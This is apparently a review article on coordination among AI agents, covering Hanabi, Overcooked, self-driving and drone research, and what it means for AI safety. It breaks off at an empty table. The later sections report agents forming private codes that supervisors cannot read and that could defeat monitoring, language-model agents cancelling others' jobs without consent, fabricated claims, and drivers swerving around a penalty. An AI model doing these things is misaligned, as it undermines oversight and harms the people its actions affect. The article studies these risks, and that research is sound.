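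It is less clear how much of this came from the documentation. Chirra and colleagues built hybrids only from programs written with the documentation. But the programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without it did at least as well with the proxies as those it wrote with it, so a hybrid that started from them might do just as well.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hayler and colleagues found that language models coordinate badly in games with a few moves. But Chirra and colleagues found that language models beat every purpose-built method in two much harder games. Both studies appeared in November 2026, and some of the same researchers worked on both.

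Two differences between the studies are obvious. Most of Hayler and colleagues' models were older, and their code agents had to write a program in one go, without running it. Chirra and colleagues measured both effects by asking three models for a program in a single step and comparing it with the refined version. These are some of the cross-play scores, with the single-step version first:

| Game | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
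|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 56 / 85 | 88 / 174 | 151 / 191 |
| Test-time Simple | 26 / 8 | 69 / 155 | 119 / 155 |
| Yokai, nine cards, with memory aid | 0.3 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 4.7 | 5.7 / 7.3 |
| Hanabi | 7.0 / 13.2 | 15.7 / 18.7 | 18.9 / 19.4 |

Refinement raised the score in 25 of 30 comparisons, and in the two kitchens shown here it helped GPT-5.6 Sol most. But GPT-6 Astra's single-step programs already beat the best trained agents in every game except Hanabi. The strongest model's performance, then, came mostly from general ability, with a smaller contribution from testing the program.

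Newer models don't fully explain this, though. When Hayler and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol as a text agent in the pet game, it signalled with the light in about 90% of trials, regardless of how much it reasoned first. Claude Opus 5 removed the barrier in none of the trials at the lowest reasoning setting and in 74% at the highest.

GPT-5.6 Sol did the opposite in Grounded Coordination Simple, the kitchen that resembles the pet game. Its single-step programs averaged 130 both with their own copies and with one another, so they evidently didn't depend on private signals. Hayler and colleagues found that agents that write code were more prone to arbitrary signals than text agents, so writing code can't be the reason. The stakes differ. Pressing the button in the kitchen loses 5 points, a quarter of the 20 earned by a correct delivery, whereas removing the barrier in the pet game loses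 half of what a correct guess earns.

The instructions also differ, which may matter more. Chirra and colleagues warned the models not to assume that partners share their conventions, and to avoid private ones that work only when the same program plays both roles. That warning is nearly a coordination-friendly definition. If it caused much of the success, the results of both studies largely support the view that capable models can avoid private codes but don't reliably do so without being told. The objective clearly matters, because stronger models form more specialized private conventions when they are told only to get a high self-play score. Running the newer coding agents on the pet game, with and without the warning, would show how much the warning contributes.

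### Does shared reading explain the success?

Two runs of the same language model have learned from the same text, so they are not strangers in the sense Hu and colleagues intended when they defined zero-shot coordination. Models from different companies were probably also trained on much of the same material. Language models might coordinate because they have memorized solutions to these benchmarks or because they have learned the same habits.

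Chirra and colleagues tested the first possibility by quizzing the models. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens or describe the coordination problem in any of them, while Claude Fable 5.1 named all six. The two models' programs still did about equally well. No model could draw any of the kitchens exactly.

The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which could not have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 90 and 80 with copies of themselves but only 31 and 36 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 74 and 81 with copies of themselves and 66 and 77 with one another. Memorized solutions therefore explain little of the programs' success in Overcooked.

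Prior knowledge matters more in Hanabi. The models scored 83% to 89% on recalling the first-level H-group conventions and 42% to 75% on applying them to examples. A model given only the rules could already predict much of what the bot would do, which off-belief agents had no way of learning.

Shared habits are harder to rule out, and testing in new kitchens doesn't check for them. For example, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs starts with whichever signal matches the kitchen's layout and changes it only if its partner misunderstands. Two programs that start this way will often agree on a signal immediately.

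Chirra and colleagues reply that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they coordinate with strangers. This is a good reply if the aim is to work with people, since Other-Play's main weakness outside Hanabi was that it discarded this kind of knowledge. It is less convincing as a defence of inter-seed cross-play. Programs that agree because their authors learned from the same text may still fail with partners who follow different conventions.

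In Hanabi, human-like partners do seem to share the habits. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.34 with the proxies and 19.50 with one another, while high-entropy agents lost more than half their points with the proxies. But Hanabi players have published their conventions online in great detail, and Chirra and colleagues tested no human partners. Partners can use language instead of guessing when both have read the same conventions or can describe them. A family's kitchen habits are probably not written down, so an agent would have to ask about them or learn them by watching.

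## Robots, driving and partners with unknown goals

Papers about coordination games often give robots and self-driving cars as a reason for the research. Chirra and colleagues mention both in their opening lines but test their agents only in games. The best evidence that Hanabi's lessons carry over to physical work would be a robot trained with an algorithm that succeeded in Hanabi. Robotics research that borrowed only the problem or the cross-play test would be weaker evidence, and a paper that only cites Hanabi as motivation is no evidence of transfer.

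We found no robot trained with Other-Play, off-belief learning or high-entropy training, although one may well exist. A large bonus for randomness is a common enough training setting that a robotics team could use one without mentioning Hanabi.

### Drones with unfamiliar teammates

*HOLA-Drone* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest case with real hardware. It addresses the same problem as Hanabi research but uses different algorithms. It trained a drone to chase targets with teammates it had not trained with. Three drones chase two others that fly twice as fast, in an arena of 3.6 by 5 metres with five obstacles. They have 100 seconds to get within 20 centimetres of each target. As in zero-shot coordination, the learner's policy stays fixed when it is paired with new teammates.

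The training method is population-based, an approach researchers developed mostly in Overcooked. The learner practises with varied partners, and more often with those that cooperate badly. Li and colleagues discuss Other-Play but do not include it in their comparison.

In simulation, each team included two partners drawn at random from four unfamiliar programs, ranging from a simple greedy chaser to an expert. Teams with the new learner caught both targets in 82% of episodes, compared with 72% for fictitious co-play, the best of the earlier methods. They had collisions in 13.67% of episodes, compared with at least 22.67% for the earlier methods. Each figure comes from 150 episodes and three training seeds, so the ten-point lead in captures is only about twice its standard error.

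Li and colleagues then flew the trained policies on small Crazyflie drones, using a motion-capture system to track everyone's position. This showed that the policies can run on real hardware, but the researchers did not compare methods in these flights, and all the teammates were drones. In addition, no drone in the task has private information that its teammates need. Trouble with new teammates could therefore come from unfamiliar situations or uneven skill as easily as from clashing conventions.

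### Separating the rules from the conventions

A robot that moves to a new household shouldn't have to relearn how to carry plates because the family stacks them differently. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built this distinction into a neural network. One part of the network learns the task and serves every partner. The other part is specific to one partner. In situation $s$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ with partner $i$ is

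$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, g(a \mid s)\, p_i(a \mid z)$$

where $g$ is the shared part, $p_i$ is the part for partner $i$, $z$ is a summary of the situation that the shared part passes on, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training pushes $g$ towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its training partners.

Suppose two players score only if they both pull lever 2 or both pull lever 4. If half of the training partners always pull lever 2 and the other half always pull lever 4, $g$ assigns each of these levers a probability of 50% and the other levers zero. With a new partner, the agent only has to learn which of the two to pull. If only lever 1 scored, $g$ would already assign it a probability of 100%, and the agent would have no convention to learn.

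Shih and colleagues tested the method in a lever game, a version of Hanabi with one colour and five ranks, and a block-placing task. In the block task, one player sees a target pattern and moves a red block, while the other moves a blue block without seeing the target. The first player has to use the red block to show where the blue one belongs, so a private code is as useful here as in Hanabi. Agents with the separated network generally adapted to new partners better than agents without it.

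The same idea worked in a card game and a construction task. But the construction task used simulated blocks on a two-by-two grid, and the partners in both tasks were programs. The method also needs repeated games with each new partner, so it addresses adapting to a partner over time but doesn't address how to coordinate at a first meeting.

People also seem to separate rules from conventions. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs play the lever game, communicating only by seeing each other's choices. After five tries, the pairs moved to a new version. Their earlier convention carried over, so they matched more often on the first attempt when the same two levers were rewarded as before than when a different pair of levers was.

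### Self-play on the road

Driving may be a counterexample to the claim that agents trained by self-play fail with strangers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program entirely by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. One network controlled up to 150 road users at a time and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human data. It beat specialized systems on three benchmarks in which the other cars ran software it had not trained with. On Waymax, one of the three, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes, and the researchers attributed only five to their driver.

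The most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, is a self-play score, because the same network drove every car. The three benchmarks do test the network with unfamiliar partners, but simple ones. In one, the other cars follow hand-written rules. In the other two, they use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead. Some of these cars follow paths recorded from human drivers, but no person was there to react to how the network drove.

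Even so, ordinary self-play agents in Hanabi lose most of their points with almost any stranger, and these drivers did not. Several features of the training and the task probably explain the difference:

- The designers supplied many of the conventions. The program earned rewards for keeping to its lane and lost points for running red lights and stop signs.
- Each simulated driver had its own random reward weights, which the others could not see. Some drove cautiously, some ran red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. A private code is worth little when so many partners might ignore it.
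- The simulator flipped and reflected the maps at random, so a fixed habit of keeping to one side would not pay. All the cars on a map shared the same reflection. Other-Play would have given each car its own, which on a road would cause head-on collisions.
- Movement is hard to misread. A car that slows down at a junction leaves room for the other car, whatever its driver intended, and both can correct a wrong guess a moment later. Nobody can take back a Hanabi card.

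#### Who gives way?

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) later tried to reproduce this work in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* and found something much closer to a private convention. They trained drivers on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, timed so that the two would crash if neither gave way.

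The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the line that marks where side-road traffic must yield, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The copies were evidently using some other cue to decide who went first. A person on the main road would expect to go first, and the absence of collisions in self-play doesn't reveal this mismatch.

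The obvious cause of this result is that Sisask and colleagues did not penalize cars for ignoring the lines. Their networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one in this test was trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's. The encounters also do not show whether a second training run would have produced a different rule. Researchers could test this by pairing drivers from separate runs, as they do in Hanabi.

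The mismatch also did less damage than a misread hint does in Hanabi. On CARLA, the benchmark with hand-written traffic, this network had 15 collisions with other vehicles, and only two came from failing to yield at a four-way stop. Sometimes both cars braked and then neither moved, so a clash of conventions can cause a delay instead of a collision when a driver is ready to brake.

#### Half an hour of human driving

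In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much driving agents trained by self-play gain from human examples. They cite Hanabi as a game where self-play leads to conventions that don't suit people. They deliberately kept the reward simple, with one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of human driving, then trained new agents by self-play with a penalty for behaving differently from that network.

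They tested each driver in 10,000 nine-second scenes, once among its own copies and once among recorded human drivers:

| Human driving used | Collisions with own copies | Collisions with recorded people | Of these, driver at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

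Of the driving methods, this one is the closest to a Hanabi algorithm. Its penalty has the same form as the one Dizdarević and colleagues used to build human proxies for Hanabi, and it belongs to the same family as piKL. But researchers had already used that family in several games, and Cornelisse and colleagues cite Diplomacy as its earlier success. The cars were also simulated.

The table shows a gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, but it is much smaller than in Hanabi. Without any human data, the drivers still reached their destination safely in 97% of scenes with recorded people. However, each scene lasts only nine seconds, so an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% means about one such collision every seven minutes, and 0.6% means about one every 25 minutes. The test is harsher than a real road in that recorded drivers can't brake or swerve in response to a mistake, but easier in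 that a strange manoeuvre can't confuse them.

The human data may have corrected the drivers' speed more than their private conventions. Drivers trained without the data finished their trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for drivers trained with it. Their positions differed from those of the recorded people by 13.33 metres along the road but only 2.39 metres across it, so they mostly followed human routes but drove them far too fast. The drivers trained with human data learned from the imitator how fast to go, which is closer to a preference than to a convention.

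Researchers disagree about whether human data is the right remedy. *SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to a model of human driving, and describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads. *TerraZero* (2026) uses self-play without human demonstrations. It criticises an earlier method that combined self-play with imitation, arguing that imitation ties a driver to the recorded behaviour when self-play could have explored beyond it.

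The evidence from driving therefore weakens the diagnosis but doesn't refute it. Self-play agents can do well among strangers when the designers write the main rules into the reward, the training partners vary, and everyone can see what the others are doing. When the reward left out a rule, as in Tartu, the agents came up with their own.

### Perfect teamwork towards the wrong goal

The Tartu drivers lost points for crossing the line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some drivers swerved into the oncoming lane and went round it. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected on CARLA. Better coordination cannot fix this problem, because a whole population of cars could use the same trick and score perfectly in cross-play.

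With a human partner, the score can be wrong because people want different things. Suppose a designer gives a kitchen team 10 points for every onion soup. Two robots from separate training runs pass each other onions without a mistake and earn 10 points per soup. A person who follows the robot's lead earns the same. But if that person wanted tomato soup, and an unwanted soup is worth −10 to them, the team has coordinated perfectly and still produced the worst possible result for them, which no test that uses the designer's score would detect.

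#### Partners with hidden preferences

In 2023, Chao Yu, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called hidden-utility self-play, or HSP. It prepares an agent for partners who care about things that the official score leaves out:

1. The designer lists events in the game, such as picking up a plate or putting an onion in a pot, and gives each a random positive or negative value.
2. One agent learns to maximize this private score, while its partner learns to maximize the official one.
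3. The designer repeats this with other values and keeps a varied set of the agents with private scores.
4. A final agent trains with all of them and tries to maximize the official score.

The final agent learns to work with a partner who, for example, hates handling plates. But it doesn't learn to give that partner what they want, because it is scored the same way whatever the partner prefers. In the kitchen above, it would coordinate smoothly with the person who prefers tomatoes but would still make onion soup.

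#### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a robot are both scored on how well they satisfy the person's wishes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The shared reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, depends on the situation $s$, the person's action $a_H$, the robot's action $a_R$ and a quantity $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$, so the robot starts with a guess and updates it by watching what the person does.

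Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants onion soup and a 30% chance that they want tomato. The right soup is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. If the robot starts on onion soup at once, it can expect

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$$

The robot could instead wait to see which ingredient the person picks up. If the delay loses it 2 points and it always interprets the choice correctly, it gets $10 - 2 = 8$ points, so it should wait. It should start at once only if it is more than 90% sure of the answer. A robot trained on the designer's fixed score would never wait, because it would have nothing to learn from the person's choice.

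But the person may have picked up the onion to put it away. If the robot interprets the action correctly with probability $r$, waiting is worth $20r - 12$, which is more than 4 only when $r$ is above 80%. Working out what someone wants therefore requires interpreting their actions, which is the problem Hanabi isolates. An assistance game keeps that problem and adds a second unknown.

Assistance games are mathematically close to Hanabi. An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP in which the person's wishes are a hidden part of the state, like a card that only one player can see. The Hanabi algorithms could be applied to it, but the results would be mixed. A robot trained with level-1 off-belief learning would treat the person's choice of ingredient as random, learn nothing from it and start on the onion soup. A level-2 robot would assume the person had acted sensibly on their wishes, so it could take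 their fetching a tomato as evidence of what they wanted, provided this was a useful step. But the designer has to list the possible wishes first, as in OvercookedV2.

#### When the person adapts too

People also change their plans in response to a partner. Suppose two cooks choose different salads, and each switches to the other's choice. If both keep switching, they will never agree. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a version of Overcooked with three equally valuable salads. They trained a group of agents to adapt to partners with fixed habits, then trained the final agent with that group. The scheme resembles the k-level reasoning that Cui and colleagues used in Hanabi.

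In a trial with 25 people, the final agent completed more tasks than agents built with earlier methods. Although the paper is about human–robot teams, the kitchen was simulated. All three salads earned the same reward, so the agent had to work out which salad its partner was making, but not whether the partner had a goal other than making salad.

### Scores that hide a lack of teamwork

A team can also reach the right goal while one partner ignores the other. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this. They describe each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first creates a condition that the second requires. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up.

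An exchange counts as constructive if the object ends up in the finished product and the players aren't just passing it back and forth. For example, passing an onion is constructive if it goes into a delivered soup, but not if it returns unused to the cook who offered it.

The researchers compared two Overcooked kitchens. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, each cook can do everything, although passing onions across the counter is quicker. They recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, and paired them with agents from four population-based methods. Two of these were fictitious co-play and HSP. The others were Zhao and colleagues' maximum entropy training and COLE, an earlier method from some of the researchers behind *HOLA-Drone*. The last two columns give the share of people's attempts to start an exchange that the agent did not take up:

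| Agent | Reward, Counter Circuit | Constructive exchanges, Counter Circuit | Ignored, Counter Circuit | Ignored, Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 38% |
| Maximum entropy training | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 37% |

Where the cooks needed each other, reward and constructive exchanges had a correlation of 0.81. In Counter Circuit the correlation was only 0.19, so reward was almost useless for judging whether the partners were working together. In self-play on that layout, pairs of COLE agents and pairs of HSP agents both earned 120 points, but the COLE pairs averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and the HSP pairs 1.8.

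Training for hidden preferences did not make HSP agents noticeably more responsive. In another test, a scripted cook kept putting onions on the counter for its partner, and the HSP agents never used one. When paired with people, they earned the highest average reward of the four methods in Forced Coordination, at 60.6, but came third in Counter Circuit.

A low number of exchanges isn't always a problem, since two people can sensibly divide a job and work separately. An ignored offer is a clearer sign of trouble, because the person has tried to cooperate and wasted the effort. The measure also can't detect a wrong goal, so a team that efficiently passes onions for a soup nobody wants would still score very well.

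Hanabi resembles Forced Coordination because players need their partner's hints to score well. A high score in Hanabi is therefore good evidence that the partners are using each other's information. But when one partner could do a shared task alone, a high score may mean only that the person has learned to work around the machine.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues also tried adding constructive exchanges to the training reward. In three of the methods, exchanges became more common and the task reward stayed about the same. These preliminary results come from training with other programs and don't show whether people would find the extra handovers helpful. An agent rewarded for exchanges might hand a person an onion that it could have carried to the pot faster itself.

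## Which findings matter for AI safety

A failure found in Hanabi matters for AI safety only if it can also occur in systems that drive, write software or book medical appointments. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results come from simulated games and are not evidence of safe coordination with people in real settings. Four findings still support claims about real-world systems, some much more strongly than others.

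### Conventions that outsiders cannot read

People supervise teams of AI agents partly by reading the agents' messages, which works only if the messages mean what they appear to mean. A supervisor reading a log of self-play games in Hanabi would see only true statements about cards, and wouldn't know that the agents used "blue" to mean "discard a card". Agents that train together for a shared score could develop similar codes in more serious work, because the score doesn't reward them for keeping their messages readable.

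Such codes could also defeat safety checks. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one model checking or competing with another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the nonprofit Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that these proposals may fail if the models learn to cooperate without anyone noticing.

More capable models don't automatically avoid private conventions. Chirra and colleagues had models of different strengths write programs for the six OvercookedV2 kitchens under two conditions. In one, they told the model to maximize only its self-play score and kept the version that scored highest when paired with a copy of itself. In the other, they told the model to write a program that would work well with independently written partners, and they let it choose the final version. Each model had the same tools and time limit in both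 conditions.

Under the self-play instructions, stronger models scored higher with their own copies and had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Under the other instructions, stronger models were more compatible with programs from separate runs. Stronger models did better at whichever goal the researchers set, so a developer who asks only for a good team result has some reason to expect more specialized conventions as models improve.

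The gap may be growing partly because a program that earns 200 points with its own copy can lose more points with an unfamiliar partner than one that earns 60. The programs are also source code, so a person can read them to find out what a plate on the counter means, which isn't possible with a trained network.

People can also understand conventions that are incompatible with each other. The finesse confuses newcomers to Hanabi, for example, but players have fully documented it. Cross-play scores therefore don't measure whether people could follow what the agents are doing. A better test would be to show people the first half of a game between two agents and ask them to predict the next moves.

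There is slightly more direct evidence that incompatible conventions can cause problems outside games. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, following Indian conventions. A second model described traffic scenes to them. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialized pair failed in 31, usually by leaving no clear path. But the researchers chose two well-known conventions, so the experiment shows how conventions clash but not how agents invent them.

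### Good scores with unhappy partners

In Hanabi trials, people scored about as well with a learned agent as with a rule-based one but trusted the learned agent less. This matters for safety because an organization watching only results would miss the difference in trust. Someone who no longer understands a system will struggle to notice its mistakes and may also overrule it when it is right.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found a related problem among language-model agents that serve different users. In one of its simulated workplaces, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a list of jobs overnight. The agents share a computing budget too small for all the jobs, and they can stop or shrink one another's work.

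Agents based on two GPT models and Qwen3.8-max interfered with colleagues' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. A company that chose a model by the total value of the completed work could therefore choose one that cancels its colleagues' jobs.

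The interference may not have caused the higher scores, since busier agents could both finish more work and interfere more. No real users took part, and another language model judged whether an agent had consent.

Trust is also a flawed measure of safety. People may like an agreeable system that misleads them, or dislike a safe one that often refuses. In Hanabi, they seemed to care a lot about obvious blunders, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous mistakes. It matters more for safety whether people can predict a system's actions and correct them in time. Participants in the Hanabi trials answered questions about predictability, but weren't tested on whether they could predict the system's actions or correct them in time.

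### Tests that no longer measure cooperation

Hanabi agents trained with the high-entropy method average 24.43 out of 25 with agents from other training runs, but the method did worst of four with the human proxies. A developer could truthfully report only the first result, and a regulator might take it as evidence that the agents cooperate well with strangers. Results from one game can also mislead about another, as the reversed rankings in Yokai showed. A claim that a system cooperates safely therefore needs support from tests with partners and on tasks that played no part in its development.

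Choosing test partners is difficult. Chirra and colleagues warn that partners made by varying the random seed, network design or training algorithm may not resemble anyone the agent will meet. Results from fictitious co-play give a reason to take this warning seriously. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, adding early, unskilled versions of the training partners was particularly important, while varying their network designs made little difference. Test partners built in different ways could likewise behave much alike.

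Pairwise tests can also miss problems that appear only in large groups. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment where language-model agents and people chose routes. Many agents based on the same model reacted in the same way to a shared warning about other drivers, which left the group as a whole worse off. Agents from two other model families also shifted towards avoiding the less-crowded road, though none of their runs met the study's full criterion for a lasting collective failure.

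Reasoning alike helps agents in Hanabi, but drivers do better when they spread out. Inter-seed cross-play rewards the same uniformity that caused problems in the driving study. Mixed groups of people and agents had lower total costs than groups made up entirely of agents, but when agents were a large share of the group, their costs were higher than the people's. The study recommends testing whole populations and reporting costs separately for people and agents.

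### Conventions that people write down

Coding agents that read the H-group documentation could play nearly as well with a bot that follows it as the bot plays with itself. Of the four findings, this is the most encouraging for safety. If agents follow rules that people have written, a supervisor can check their behaviour against the text. Such rules could cover who gives way, how one agent hands work to another and when an agent must ask permission.

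Written instructions also helped in a more realistic task from Paliskara and colleagues. In their simulated clinic, agents for different patients have to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, which means rebooking someone else. The researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Claude Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. With these instructions, both teams did better than a single agent that handled every patient without them. But the instructions targeted failures in these same scenarios, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

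Hanabi doesn't test whether an agent would follow a rule that lowers its score, because H-group conventions help a team win. Some of the self-play drivers in Tartu evaded such a rule by swerving around the line that penalized running a red light. The network in the hybrid Hanabi method may also depart from the written conventions if it gains enough by doing so.

Publishing a convention makes an agent more predictable only in the cases the text covers. Chirra and colleagues told their agents to expect partners with the same documentation to differ in risk-taking, tactics and tie-breaking. Hammond and colleagues write that agents also have to connect words to actions in the same way, which is harder if their developers gave them different tools.

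Conventions chosen early may also be hard to change. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) worry in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that widespread deployment could lock in poor ones. A country that has built its roads and cars for driving on the left can't easily switch, and companies whose agents all rely on one protocol could have similar difficulty.

#### Training with and without human data

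Many human conventions are not written down. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the simplified Overcooked, describes two ways to prepare an agent for them. A designer can train the agent for the actual task, using people or models of people as partners, or train it on something broader, such as cooperating with many kinds of partner, and hope that this includes people.

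Shah notes that an agent trained by fictitious co-play, which uses no human data, scored higher with people in Overcooked than an agent trained with a model of human play. But the fictitious co-play agent doesn't learn the particular habits that would make working with people more efficient. Shah compares it to a language model that has learned from the whole internet and may still give off-topic answers to a question. A designer can train an agent broadly first and then adjust it to the real task.

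Shah regarded the choice as unsettled and mainly wanted to know which approach would produce more useful agents. Human data helps safety by steering agents towards conventions that people already understand. It can also pass on bad habits, and Hammond and colleagues list undesirable dispositions learned from human data among the risks of multi-agent systems. Half an hour of recorded human driving made self-play drivers behave more like people, but a larger sample of recordings from reckless drivers would also have made them more humanlike.

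### What Hanabi cannot show

Dafoe and colleagues classify games by how far the players' interests agree, and cite Hanabi as an example of pure common interest. They argue that research on such games needs to be done alongside work on mixed motives, where interests partly conflict and trust, deception and commitment become problems. A Hanabi player has no reason to deceive a partner, and the rules don't allow false hints. Even a perfect record in the game is therefore almost no evidence of whether an agent would lie when it had something to gain.

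Deception can appear when agents serve different people. Paliskara and colleagues list fabricated claims among the behaviours associated with poor results in their teams. Their agents did badly even though they had language and a way to send messages. In the task with a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for one agent serving everybody. In the clinic task, Opus 5 teams did better when they could not message one another directly, although they still had shared patient notes.

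Hanabi players also know exactly what their partners want. Without that knowledge, watching someone for longer may not help. In an example by the researcher Jesse Clifton, which Shah summarizes in the Alignment Newsletter, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the second player has refused every offer below $4 over many rounds. They may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or they may be committed to refusing unfair offers. Both explanations fit every round so far. But in a single final game, a player who cared only about reputation would accept $1, while one committed to refusing unfair offers would reject it. If an agent wrongly assumed the player cared only about reputation and offered $1, it would get nothing instead of $9.

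Clifton also considers two developers with different goals whose agents each enforce a deal they regard as fair. If the deals differ, each agent may punish the other for breaking an agreement that the other never accepted. This resembles the clash over blue hints, with retaliation added. A Hanabi team can lose at most 25 points, but Shah comments in the Alignment Newsletter that the best action depends strongly on who the partner is, and that a wrong guess can be arbitrarily bad.

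Cooperation in Hanabi can't hurt anyone outside the team, but real-world cooperation can. Firms that agree to raise prices, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues point out that some cooperative skills are also useful for coercion and deception, since an agent that learns to send messages others believe can use them to mislead. They still expect broad gains in cooperative ability to do more good than harm, partly because improvements in coercion may cancel out if everyone makes them, but Hanabi can't test this.

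### Coordination failure among other risks

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Hanabi research is about miscoordination, which they expect to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. It would remain a risk mainly in the near term, and where agents lack the time or resources to communicate, as in a sudden emergency on the road. They think conflict and collusion could get worse as AI systems become more capable.

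Dafoe and colleagues separate cooperation from alignment, the problem of making an AI system want what its user intends. If alignment succeeds, the system and its user have entirely common interests, as Hanabi players do. They could still fail to coordinate because of private conventions, but a Hanabi score doesn't help achieve alignment in the first place. Their agenda focuses on cases where the interests of several people or groups all count. It covers understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions such as courts or voting systems. Hanabi tests only the first two, and only among players on the same side.

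In a 2021 article, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, Dafoe and other colleagues divided the field into cooperation between AI systems, between AI and people, and between people with AI's help. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives Hanabi as an example of the first and machine translation as an example of the third. Shah sees three ways in which this work could lower the risk of catastrophe:

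- AI systems that cooperate well with any partner may avoid traps such as failed bargaining.
- Systems that understand people may be easier to align.
- Better cooperation among people could help with dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

Shah was most optimistic about the last of these, which is the furthest from Hanabi. Shah also doubted that multi-agent reinforcement learning, the approach behind most Hanabi agents, was the best way to build cooperative AI. He suggested training a large language model and then adjusting it with human judgements. The later success of coding agents in OvercookedV2 and Yokai partly supports this view, although Chirra and colleagues gave the models instructions and did not train them further.

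### Teams in which nobody checks the result

Agents that share a goal and a language can still fail in a way that Hanabi would not reveal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

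The task had two targets: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The budget allows treatment for only 14 patients, so meeting it means missing at least half of the cases. Meeting the 95% target means catching 27 cases, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

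In one task, teams of more capable models fell further behind a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. These results don't fit the expectation that failures among agents with a common goal will diminish as the agents become more capable, and a good result on one task would not have reliably predicted a good result on the other.

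Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did. Pairs playing Hanabi have little opportunity for this because they take turns, every turn requires an action, and there is no third player who could give a hint instead. Nine copies of one model could have perfectly compatible conventions and still each leave checking the program to the others.

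The researchers also tried several ways of organizing the teams. The table gives the gain in the share of cases caught over an ordinary team, before and after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Gain in points | Gain after adjustment | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
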